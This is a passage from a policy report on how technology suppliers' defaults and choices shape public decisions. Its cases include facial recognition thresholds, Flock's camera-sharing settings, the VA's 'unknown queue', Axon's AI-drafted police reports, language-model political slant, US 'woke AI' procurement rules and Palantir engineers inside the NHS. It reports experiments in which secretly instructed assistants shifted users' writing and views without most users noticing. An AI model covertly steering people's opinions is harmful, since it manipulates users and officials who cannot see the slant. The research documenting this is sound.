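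Outside scrutiny of the bias came late. Ministers had known of it since October 2024, according to a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of it more than a year later, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls "disappointing". In November 2026 the government promised new legislation and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

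Police do sometimes move away from a supplier's default and stay there. The Metropolitan Police's live cameras, which scan faces in the street, use software from the Japanese company NEC. The force originally kept NEC's default threshold of 0.6, as ID Tech reported. The National Physical Laboratory tested that software too and found one false match at 0.62 and none at 0.64. The force has used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. (Scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so 0.64 here is not a laxer standard than 0.80 on the national database.)

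### Sharing settings: who can search the cameras

Flock Safety, an American company, supplies police with cameras that read number plates and software to search the results. A department can turn on a setting called National Lookup, which lets police elsewhere in the country search its cameras for a particular plate. A department can search other departments' cameras nationwide only if it shares its own. By August 2025, 75% of Flock's police customers had joined National Lookup, according to a letter from US senator Ron Wyden described in *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

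The condition is easy to defend as fair, since everyone who benefits also contributes. Under it, a small-town police chief who wants to trace a stolen car across a state line has to let outside agencies search the town's cameras. The condition also benefits Flock, whose product becomes more valuable with every department that joins.

Many police departments did not realise that the outsiders with access to their data included federal agencies. Flock had given trial access to Customs and Border Protection, the Secret Service, the navy's criminal investigators and Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The border agency regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*. One police department told the outlet that it had not known it was sharing data with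 the agency. ICE also had indirect access, because local officers sometimes ran searches for it.

The deputy police chief of Renton, near Seattle, told Kaste (2025) that his department had never ticked a box to give federal agencies access. Flock's spokesperson replied that the company had never opted a department into any sharing that the department had not chosen.

Both statements can be true, because a department may have turned on National Lookup without knowing that the network included federal users. The department chose to share, but Flock decided who counted as part of the network and how clearly to label them. An official who ticks "national" expecting police in other states to search the data has agreed to that, but not to searches by border agents.

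Flock changed its settings for federal users in August 2025, around the time Illinois audited its data sharing. Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* announced a separate "Federal" label for these users and said the company would no longer add them to statewide or nationwide searches. In the same statement, Flock's chief executive admitted that the company had "inadvertently provided incomplete information" publicly and promised to correct it. Flock also paused its federal trials.

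Flock Safety's *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* later described a stricter default. Federal users cannot see that a local department is on the system unless the department allows it. A federal agency must then ask for access, and the department must accept. Flock's *Does Flock Share Data with ICE or Federal Agencies* now states that the company does not work with ICE and that communities control federal access.

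These changes come close to a before-and-after test of the supplier's influence. A department that did nothing could go from possibly exposed to hidden, and this required no change to federal law or the cameras. The earlier arrangement was therefore a design choice, though it may not have reflected any view about immigration. A company seeking federal customers would have had a commercial reason to let them try the whole network, whatever it thought about deportation.

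In California, where the law forbids police to share such data across state lines, Flock went further and turned National Lookup off for everyone. Flock Safety's *Flock Implements Enhanced Guardrails Across California* says that the company "takes full accountability" for the situation in the state and has started to log every change to the settings. Without such a log, a department and its supplier can disagree about who changed a setting and have no record to settle it.

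A department's contract can matter as much as its settings. The ACLU (2025) reported that Flock's default agreement gave the company a right to share data with federal and local agencies for "investigative purposes", even where a department had restricted the data to its own officers. This isn't evidence that Flock used that right in any particular case.

### The "unknown queue" at a veterans' hospital

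A workflow also has defaults, because designers must decide what happens when someone leaves a step incomplete. In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began using a new health record system at its hospital in Spokane, Washington. Cerner, which Oracle later bought, supplied the system.

Doctors used the system to order scans, tests and appointments. If an order's destination did not match an entry on the drop-down menu, the system sent the order to a holding folder called the "unknown queue", according to *Roughly 150 Patients Harmed by Flaw in the New VA Medical Records* (2022). Doctors did not know the folder existed and the system did not warn them, so they believed somebody else would now deal with the order.

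By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had ended up in the queue, about 8,500 of them for radiology, according to Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022). VA reviewers carried out 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm. They classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor, MeriTalk reported.

One of the major cases involved a homeless patient at risk of suicide. A clinician ordered follow-up psychiatric care, but the order went to the queue and nobody made the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line, holding a razor and planning suicide, and was then admitted to a psychiatric hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient safety issues with VA Cerner EHR caused harm to veterans*.

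Storing badly addressed orders is sensible, since the system might otherwise lose them. But the designers could have made the system refuse an order until the doctor chose a valid destination. That would have annoyed busy doctors and slowed them down, and some might have picked any destination just to clear the message. It would also have alerted the one person who knew what the patient needed. The default kept ordering quick and left the checking to staff who did not know they had to do it.

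The fallback was part of the supplier's system. In *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), the VA's inspector general criticised the supplier for failing to tell users about the queue and for leaving the VA to deal with the consequences. The supplier's executives told Congress in July 2022 that the system needed further updates, according to TechNation. The VA's deputy secretary had said the problems were resolved, but hundreds of orders were still in the queue that month.

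The company's assumptions about how people work affected who received care, though presumably nobody there wanted veterans to miss appointments. A different product, with the same doctors and patients, could easily have shown an error message instead.

### Police reports without a first draft

Axon makes body-worn cameras for police and sells Draft One, software that uses ChatGPT to write the first draft of a police report from the camera's audio. The officer edits the text and exports it.

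Draft One did not keep the AI's original draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, concluded in July 2025 that the finished record therefore could not show whether the officer or the software had written a passage. If a report described a suspect reaching for his waistband and nothing in the recording supported it, a defence lawyer would want to know whether the officer had added the movement from memory or the software had made it up. The officer might honestly not remember which. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, nobody could compare them either.

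A police captain in Lafayette, Indiana, told Politico in 2024 that his department had no way to search for reports that contained AI text, and the department gave the EFF the same answer six months later.

Axon, not the police, chose to discard the drafts. One of its product managers said the company wanted to spare police and prosecutors extra work in disclosing documents to the defence. Axon has promoted its audit log as the main way to check how officers use the product, but the EFF obtained examples and found that they revealed little.

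The explanation shows that Axon had the convenience of police and prosecutors in mind. Police departments buy Draft One and prosecutors work with its reports, while defendants have no say in the purchase. A product designed for defence lawyers would surely have kept every draft. The final report might have been identical, but a court could have checked it against the drafts.

The EFF reported that the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance, at least for now.

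California's Senate Bill 524, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires police to state on a report that they used AI to write it. They must also keep the first draft, and a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on, for as long as they keep the final report. A California police department can therefore no longer meet its legal duties with a product that discards the first draft, even if the supplier thinks discarding it is more convenient.

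## Language models: the values trained and prompted into the assistant

Draft One runs on ChatGPT, so a police report drafted with it reflects choices made by both OpenAI and Axon. OpenAI decided much about how the model writes, and Axon later chose to discard the drafts.

Suppose a city housing official asks an AI assistant for a one-page briefing on whether to cap rents, and the draft gives three arguments for a cap and one against. Nobody told the assistant to favour rent caps, but the supplier's choices could have tilted the draft in several ways.

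### Where the choices enter

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. If more of those documents argue for rent caps than against them, the model will probably produce arguments in favour more readily. The supplier chose the documents, but it may not have considered rent policy when doing so.

In the next stage, feedback training, people or another model compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and the supplier adjusts the model to make that kind of answer more likely. Some suppliers train towards a written statement of values, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Raters applying a seemingly harmless rule that answers should show concern for vulnerable people might prefer drafts about tenants facing eviction to drafts about homes that developers would never build.

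A language model's political slant seems to come from both its initial training and the later training that turns it into an assistant. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) compares chat models with base models, which have not had the later training. Both kinds mostly gave left-leaning policy recommendations for the United States, but the base models leaned less. Another language model classified the political leaning of each recommendation, so any slant in that model would have affected the result.

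The supplier then writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. The user does not normally see it. An instruction to "recommend one option" would turn the official's summary of the arguments into advice. A company that resells the model inside its own product can add its own instructions.

Suppliers also train models to refuse some requests, and may add filters that block certain subjects. An official who gets an outright refusal knows that something is missing, but a draft that leaves out a subject gives no such sign. The supplier can also update any of this, so the same request might produce a different briefing in June than in March, even though nobody at the city changed anything.

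### What a government customer can see and change

A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is the best official guide to what customers can find out. It lists what federal agencies should ask of suppliers. The table combines the memo's list with the usual commercial arrangements.

| Layer | What the customer can usually see | What the customer can usually change |
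|---|---|---|
| Training data | A summary in the model's documentation | Very little, except by choosing another model |
| Feedback training | Test scores, and the statement of values if the supplier publishes one | Sometimes the customer can train the model further |
| System prompt | The supplier's instructions, if it agrees to disclose them | The customer can add instructions, but not usually remove the supplier's |
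| Refusals and filters | The usage policy and the types of output blocked | Some filters, if the supplier agrees |
| Updates | Notice of changes, if the contract requires it | Sometimes the customer can keep an older version for a while |

The memo advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, where possible. An official couldn't tell just by reading them whether the model's answers would favor rent caps. But an agency has more control over an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, because it can run the model on its own computers, retrain it and decide when to update it. The agency still can't examine the training data unless the developer publishes that too.

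Staff who use a public chatbot without permission bypass whatever control their employer has, because it cannot add instructions to a chatbot it doesn't know they are using. Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that British council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly", sometimes with sensitive case notes. One interviewee spoke of over a thousand users a month.

### Experiments with slanted assistants

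Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

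People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good. The assistant's slant shifted the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations in either direction, but the views people reported in a later survey by only about 0.2. In that survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

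Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Even among those whose views it contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced. The participants who wrote fastest were the most affected, so officials writing to tight deadlines may be especially susceptible.

Sterling Williams-Ceci led a larger follow-up with several of the same researchers, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the study included 2,582 people across two experiments. In the first, suggestions in favour of standardised school tests moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect. About 30% of the people given the assistant accepted none of its words, but their attitudes moved too.

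*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the ones on the screen. The housing official might have thought of the unbuilt homes when starting from a blank page, but not when checking three fluent paragraphs about evictions.

Warnings may not help much. In the second of the Williams-Ceci experiments, telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. However, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that, among 2,144 Americans who discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, the model was less persuasive to those warned that its training data favoured the opposing party. That warning gave people a partisan reason to distrust the model, which a routine notice on an official's screen would not. People in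 a debate also know they are being argued with, which may not be true of people accepting a suggested sentence ending.

Language models can influence readers as well as writers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed mock search results to 2,004 people, whose support for policies moved towards the position in the AI summary.

### A hidden instruction or the model's own leaning

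The Jakesch and Williams-Ceci experiments used a system prompt to tell the assistant which side to take, so they show what a slanted prompt can do, but not whether an ordinary model's leanings have the same effect.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested the effects of trained and prompted values separately. American voters discussed a policy issue with a model and moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. The shift came entirely from models instructed to argue one side, which moved voters over 10 points more than models without such instructions did. The researchers found no effect from the uninstructed models, and their results were precise enough to rule out the smallest shift they had decided in advance would matter.

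An earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), found that models' own leanings moved people towards Joe Biden in the 2024 presidential race. The newer result is a good reason to doubt that this happens generally, although a conversation about a candidate differs from one about a policy.

A model can still bias a briefing without persuading the official who asked for it. The official may keep the same opinion of rent caps and send the biased draft to the mayor because it reads well. Jakesch and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the slant had more than twice as much effect on people's writing as on their beliefs.

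A model's overall political score does little to predict this. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that many models with moderate overall scores gave strongly partisan answers that cancelled out in the average. The same model could be to the left of most Democrats on one subject and to the right of most Republicans on another. A housing department therefore needs to know how its assistant answers questions about housing in particular.

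### Evidence on public decisions

The experiment closest to an official's work is in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a city mayor and divide the remaining funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each participant proposed a split, discussed it with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, and then made a final decision. The assistant had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

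After a short chat with the conservative assistant, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or $570,000 if the city had $10 million left to spend, and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal assistant cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Participants who recognised the bias were no less affected by it. Nearly half had asked the assistant for its opinion, so many of them were seeking the advice they got.

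The participants were members of the public, without budget staff, a council to convince or voters to face. No experiment of this kind on serving officials appears to have been published. Studies of policy drafting have tested the models instead. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian bills and concluded that invented material was a greater risk than a steady political leaning. For the mayor, a made-up statistic about rents could be more misleading than a missing argument.

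### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has tried to control models' values through its purchasing. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. ("Woke" is a mostly disparaging word for progressive views on subjects such as race and gender.) The order allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The order's first requirement is "truth-seeking", which means models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", under which models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can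 readily see them. A supplier could therefore keep some political positions in its system prompt if it showed them to users.

The budget office's memo implementing the order requires agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, add them to existing ones. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

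Every supplier must provide its usage policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback. For more sensitive uses, an agency can also ask about system prompts, filters, bias test results and any changes a reseller has made. It can ask whether the supplier adjusted the model to comply with another country's regulations. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

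The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how this works in a contract. The department issued it in May, two months after the deadline. Suppliers must test for bias, including with "prompt pairs" where feasible. For example, a tester might ask for the best case for rent caps, then the best case against them, and check whether one answer is longer, more hesitant or full of warnings. Suppliers must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, and the department can withhold payment if they don't fix a problem. The clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories.

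Other agencies took longer or asked for less. The Pentagon sent its buyers template wording in October 2026. That month, a new clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, dropped most references to the two principles. The clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said the change showed that the requirement had been unworkable, both technically and in contracts.

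Suppliers had complained about being held responsible for other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose platform runs models it did not build, called this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption". The budget office had recognised part of the problem, noting that a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer does.

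Public information about compliance mostly covers rules and templates. It is unclear whether any agency has rejected a model for breaking the principles or any supplier has changed one to satisfy them.

### Whose idea of neutral?

The first argument for the order is that federal agencies serve people of every party, who never agreed to a supplier's politics. Competition may not solve the problem, because rival models lean in similar ways. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with 2.49 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues and found "strikingly similar biases" on most of the issues. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, The Washington Post found that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive issues, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time and never gave only right-leaning ones.

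Switching suppliers might therefore change the city's rent-cap briefing very little. A large customer that demands balance could change what all suppliers offer. The Energy Department's wording also protects both sides, since it forbids a model to favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default.

Critics reply that the government is replacing the supplier's values with its own. The order's only example of a dogma is an idea that the president's opponents tend to support, though the budget office's memo and the Energy Department's clause both omit the example. The government also decides what counts as a violation, and the GSA clause lets it test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objects that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the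 Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, says an administration could still use the vaguer new wording to press its own agenda, though he thinks the shorter clause makes that harder.

There is already some reason to worry about how officials might use the label. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, Trump called it a radical-left, woke company, although the dispute was about permitted uses rather than slanted answers.

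The two principles can also conflict. A truthful answer about who won the 2020 presidential election disadvantages one political viewpoint, while an answer that treats both views equally is misleading. Someone has to decide which questions have a correct answer and which call for balance. Similarly, Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a neutral point that nobody has defined.

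The disclosure rules are easier to defend than the neutrality rule, because an agency can read a system prompt whichever party is in power. But an administration could choose questions for a bias test that detect only its opponents' views. Outsiders could check for this if agencies published their prompt pairs and results, but the budget office's memo does not require them to publish either.

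## Vendor engineers working inside government

The decisions a vendor's engineer makes while working in an agency's offices are harder to check than a model's system prompt, which the agency can ask to read. The engineer and an official may settle a question in conversation and write nothing down. Much of what is publicly known about this way of working comes from former Palantir staff, who are mostly proud of it.

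Palantir expected its forward deployed engineers to spend three or four days a week with the customer, according to Nabeel Qureshi's *Reflections on Palantir* (2024). Qureshi worked for the company for eight years, one of them in an Airbus factory in Toulouse.

### From the first visit to the finished product

In a hypothetical hospital, 40 patients are well enough to leave but still occupy beds. Fifteen will each wait a day for the pharmacy to prepare their medicines, and the other 25 will each wait ten days for the council to arrange care at home. The hospital asks a software supplier for help, and the supplier sends an engineer.

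The engineer starts by learning the work. Judelson (2023), in *The unconventional Palantir principles that catalyzed a generation of startups*, advises engineers to do the customer's job for an extended period instead of interviewing people about it. An engineer who spends a month with a hospital discharge team will learn things that no list of requirements contains, such as which pharmacist to ring on a Friday afternoon.

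The engineer and the hospital then choose a first problem. The hospital already has the pharmacy's data, but the council holds the data on home care. Qureshi writes that engineers had to produce something useful quickly to win a customer's trust, and that some 8-to-12-week pilots were spent almost entirely on getting access to data. An engineer in that position will probably start with the pharmacy.

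If the new tool halves the wait for medicines, it saves the 15 patients a total of 7.5 days in hospital. Cutting the wait for home care by only a tenth would save 25 days. A manager who saw both figures might well choose the home care project, even though it is slower, but the engineer may never have had a reason to calculate the second figure.

The engineer then negotiates with the people who control each data source, cleans the records and maps them to objects such as patients and prescriptions. Qureshi says that some data owners had real security concerns and others were protecting their position in the organisation. An engineer with the chief executive's support can often overcome both kinds of objection, even though the real security concerns should not be overridden.

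The engineer builds the tool in days or weeks. Qureshi admits that code written this fast usually contains "hacky workarounds". In the hospital, the engineer might leave out patients with no planned discharge date because their records keep breaking the list. If nobody writes this down, staff will not know why some patients never appear.

The engineers then train the users, which also establishes habits. Judelson points out that customers often can't picture how they will work with a new technology, so the engineers can "establish the first patterns" for them. In one early Palantir project, which led to a deal worth over $100 million, the customer had no users for the first 6 to 12 months. Palantir's team did the analysis and briefed the customer's chief executive directly. In a public body, the same arrangement would have the supplier's staff analyse the evidence and present it to the person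 making the decision.

Finally, the engineers bring lessons back to Palantir, where the product team turns what they built for one customer into something the company can sell to others. Qureshi says much of Foundry began this way, including its tools for importing data, drawing charts and building applications. The hospital also benefits, because it gets tools that earlier customers have already tested.

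The supplier also leaves with a detailed understanding of how the hospital works. Shadbolt told the Health and Social Care Committee that Palantir would have gained "a huge amount of insight" into the NHS's workflows and the questions its staff ask of the data. He wanted the NHS to keep more of that value, because taxpayers had paid for it. Martin Wrigley, an MP who has read the contract, said at the same hearing that it lets Palantir keep know-how. Stan reports that the government plans to start a new tender in late 2027. The NHS therefore has about a year to write down what a rival bidder would need to know.

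Customers may not be sure what data the supplier will keep. During the Metropolitan Police's conduct pilot, the force's data protection officer said it was "not currently clear" whether Palantir would retain police data afterwards or train its own AI on it, according to Computer Weekly.

### Who chooses the priorities

The choice between medicines and home care affects which patients go home sooner, so it is a decision about public priorities even if everyone involved thinks of it as project planning. Customers sometimes make this kind of choice themselves. Airbus's chief executive told Qureshi's team that his biggest problem was building A350 aircraft faster, and the team built software for that purpose.

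But suppliers have commercial reasons to prefer some problems to others. Judelson says his engineering team mainly aimed to solve problems that were "blocking customer adoption, or that could unlock new growth". A tool that every ward uses every morning does more for adoption than a one-off study of home care, even if the study would help patients more.

Palantir gives its engineers a lot of freedom. In its advertisement for the job in London, it asks for people who "don't wait to be told what to do next", and who will make design decisions and manage relationships with everyone from ordinary users to executives. It requires only six months' work experience after university. A good engineer with those qualities could help a hospital a great deal, perhaps by noticing a problem its managers had missed, but could also settle a question that the managers did not realise was theirs to decide.

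Another supplier's engineer would probably have started with the pharmacy too, because short pilots and the need to impress are common to the whole business model. A hospital could reduce this pressure by ranking its own problems before the engineer arrives.

### AI companies adopt the role

*The Palantirization of Everything*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, uses "Palantirization" partly to mean placing engineers inside a customer's organisation, often for months. Fortune (2026) reports that such roles are spreading across technology companies and that some at Anthropic pay as much as $400,000. Palantir was advertising posts dedicated to particular clients, including NATO and the government of Norway.

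In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has chosen Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant runs on Anthropic's model, Claude, and will first help people find work or training. Anthropic's engineers will work alongside civil servants and developers at the Government Digital Service throughout the project.

The assistant will direct people to services according to their circumstances. If a former care worker asks for help, it could first suggest vacancies in care homes or a course that leads to better-paid work. Ministers and the care worker may each have a view on which is better. When a civil servant and a supplier's engineer write the assistant's instructions together, it could be hard to tell afterwards who chose what it suggests first.

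Anthropic's announcement says more than most about handing over skills. Its stated goal is "ensuring the UK government can independently maintain the system", but it sets no deadline and no test of success. Maintaining the system could mean fixing faults, or being able to rewrite the assistant's instructions and replace Claude with another model. GDS staff might learn to do all of that and still have no say in how Anthropic trains the next version of Claude.

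The commercial terms are unusual. When GDS (2025) advertised for organisations to develop a similar assistant, also aimed first at people entering or returning to work, it gave the estimated value as £0. An unpaid supplier presumably expects some other benefit, and an obvious one would be experience of how government services operate.

The United States may also bring vendor engineers into government. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026), Anthropic says that about 500 American federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, and promises a programme to help agencies implement it, though this help may not involve engineers working inside the agencies.

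### Administrative access to patient data

In 2026 the NHS had to explain how much access its suppliers' engineers had to patients' records. The dispute was about the National Data Integration Tenant, the part of the Federated Data Platform where NHS England collects and prepares data for national use. Records arrive there with identifying details, which staff remove before the data moves on.

NHS England's *NHS Federated Data Platform data protection impact assessment* (2026), published in January, named only NHS England staff as having access to directly identifiable data. In May, Digital Health's *Palantir to be granted ‘unlimited access’ to NHS patient data* (2026) described an internal briefing note that the Financial Times had seen. The note set out a plan to give staff from Palantir and other companies broad "admin" roles instead of having them apply for access case by case.

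The National Data Guardian, Nicola Byrne, is an independent official who advises the health system on its use of patient data. She and the Information Commissioner's Office had reviewed the assessment. On 3 June she published a statement saying that some contractors also had access, and added, "We were not aware of this." She asked NHS England to explain the discrepancy.

NHS England admitted the error and apologised in its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*. Three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the area to support it around the clock. As of 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access for particular projects. NHS England added that engineers could see identifiable data when a technical task required it, but did not do so routinely. A minister's written answer in Hansard listed three more Palantir contractors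 with administrative rights in the platform's national instance, where NHS England uses the prepared data.

Preet Kaur Gill, then the responsible health minister, told the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 June that everyone with access needed a legitimate purpose, that all access was time-limited, and that audits would show who had done what. In a written answer two weeks earlier, she had more cautiously described administrative access as "time-limited where appropriate". Ayub Bhayat, the NHS England director in charge of the platform, told the committee that external contractors had to renew their access every three months. In its response, NHS England mentioned the same three-month check and a monthly audit of the logs.

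The auditors are a separate team but also work for NHS England. Wrigley asked whether NHS England was therefore auditing itself, and Bhayat confirmed that it was and called this normal. Gill maintained that the correction had changed only the description of who had access, not the access itself. That may be true of the correction, but it doesn't address the newspaper's report that the method of approval was changing.

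Another written answer in Hansard cited NHS England's detailed assessment of the access needed to run the platform safely. On 28 July the National Data Guardian replied that she could not independently verify that the access was technically necessary. Her office does not run the platform, and she has no power to investigate. She still supported the programme's aims, but warned that people quickly lose confidence when they are surprised by who can see their data.

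She did not allege in either statement that an engineer misused a record. The episode is mainly about privacy and honest documentation, which the safeguards address reasonably well. The safeguards are less suited to checking a supplier's influence on decisions. The three Palantir engineers also configure the platform and manage settings that apply across it. An auditor can see in a log that one of them changed a setting, but needs considerable technical knowledge to recognise that the change will alter what officials see.

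### When only the supplier can explain the system

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, shows how much harm can follow when a public body cannot check what its supplier's engineers tell it. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them between 1999 and 2015 for offences such as theft and false accounting.

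Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office denied this for years, but the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* (2019) that it was possible. A subpostmaster who said the figures had changed by themselves might have been right but had no way to prove it.

Prosecutors also relied on a Fujitsu engineer, Gareth Jenkins, to tell courts that the system worked. He gave evidence at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that Jenkins had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that he had not understood the duties of an expert witness. The Court of Appeal overturned Misra's conviction in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

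Jenkins was not a forward deployed engineer, and Horizon's faults were errors rather than expressions of anyone's values. But a supplier has an interest in defending its product, and the Post Office let the supplier's account of Horizon influence the outcome of criminal cases. The Post Office also wanted to believe that Horizon was reliable, so an independent engineer would have helped only if its managers had been willing to listen.

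Before the Swiss army bought anything, its internal assessors warned of a similar dependence: it would need Palantir's own specialists to introduce and run the software, the Swiss magazine *Republik* reported in December 2025. This is a practical worry as well as a political one, because in a crisis those specialists might be unavailable or Palantir might have other priorities. The assessors had not used the system, so their forecast carries less weight than evidence from a customer who had.

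Nobody seems to have measured how embedded software engineers affect public decisions. The closest quantitative evidence is about management consultants. In *The Impact of Management Consultants on Public Service Efficiency* (2019), Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues analysed four years of data from 120 English hospital trusts. Trusts that spent more on consultants tended to become less efficient.

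That result should make hospitals sceptical of claims that outside experts will pay for themselves. However, struggling hospitals are more likely to hire consultants, and statistical controls can only partly separate the effects of a hospital's troubles from those of the consultants' advice. An average also hides the projects that worked. Consultants mostly sell advice, while a forward deployed engineer leaves behind working software. The study also measured efficiency, not whose priorities the hospital followed.

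An independent evaluation may provide better evidence on the NHS platform itself. NHS England awarded the contract for it in February 2026, but Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the committee that the findings would not be available for some years.

### People who move between Palantir and the state

Palantir has long recruited from the organisations it sells to. Judelson left the American civil service to join, and says the company hired former Navy SEAL commanders whom its military customers already knew by reputation. Qureshi mentions recruits from the army and the CIA. In Britain, Palantir hired Indra Joshi in 2022, after she led work on AI at NHSX, the health service's digital unit.

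A former official understands the work, which should make the vendor's software better. The official also knows who makes the decisions, what worries them and how to word a proposal they will accept. A smaller supplier with an equally good product may not have anyone with that knowledge.

Officials who move into government from outside raise a different concern, that they may favour a former client or simply share its view of the problem. Ben Coleman, an MP on the Health and Social Care Committee, cited Financial Times reports about Samantha Jones, the health department's most senior civil servant. She had advised Carnall Farrar, a consultancy in Palantir's winning consortium, while the NHS was choosing its supplier. Gill replied that, as she understood it, none of the people named in the reports had taken part in discussing who should get the contract.

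Coleman also raised the case of a former joint chair of hospital trusts in north-west London, who had argued for extending Palantir's work to GP data even though, according to one hospital's board papers, he was excluded from decisions about the company. A person barred from voting on a decision can still influence it informally, for example by email. But the committee had no evidence that any of these connections had changed a decision, and officials who had never met anyone from Palantir might have reached the same conclusions.

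### What the NHS can do for itself

An in-house team of about 150 built the national products under Bartlett, which is the strongest evidence against the idea that Palantir's engineers run the NHS platform. A public body with that many engineers can choose which problem to work on first, write its own definitions and notice when a supplier's suggestion serves the supplier's interests. NHS England also maintains that it assigns tasks to the 33 outside engineers in the data preparation area.

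It is less clear how long that capacity will last. Bartlett has left and founded his own company. Bhayat told MPs there would "absolutely be fewer" digital staff in the NHS than in 2024, because the government was shrinking both NHS England and the regional boards that plan local services. He said data engineers in his team earned between £49,000 and £90,000, which he called quite competitive. Danny Beales, another MP on the committee, thought the private sector paid £70,000 to £100,000 for similar work. The best-paid jobs at AI companies pay far more than either range.

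A national team also can't work alongside every discharge nurse. Gill acknowledged that some hospitals lack the IT staff to introduce the platform's tools. These hospitals most need a supplier's engineer but are least able to question one. A manager at the hypothetical hospital could check whether its own staff can manage without the engineer by asking them to put the missing patients back on the discharge list while the engineer is on holiday.

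## Lock-in: why the supplier's choices outlast the contract

A hospital that dislikes how its discharge list works can ask the supplier to change it, and a supplier that fears losing the customer will probably listen. The hospital's threat to leave becomes less believable as the cost of leaving rises.

The economist Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) showed that two products can be interchangeable before a purchase but not afterwards, because the buyer would then have to pay to switch. Suppliers therefore compete hard for new customers, sometimes at a loss, and make the money back later. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's *Information Rules* (1999) applied this idea, advising buyers to count retraining and data conversion as part of a product's price and to bargain before they commit.

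### How much a supplier can charge before the customer leaves

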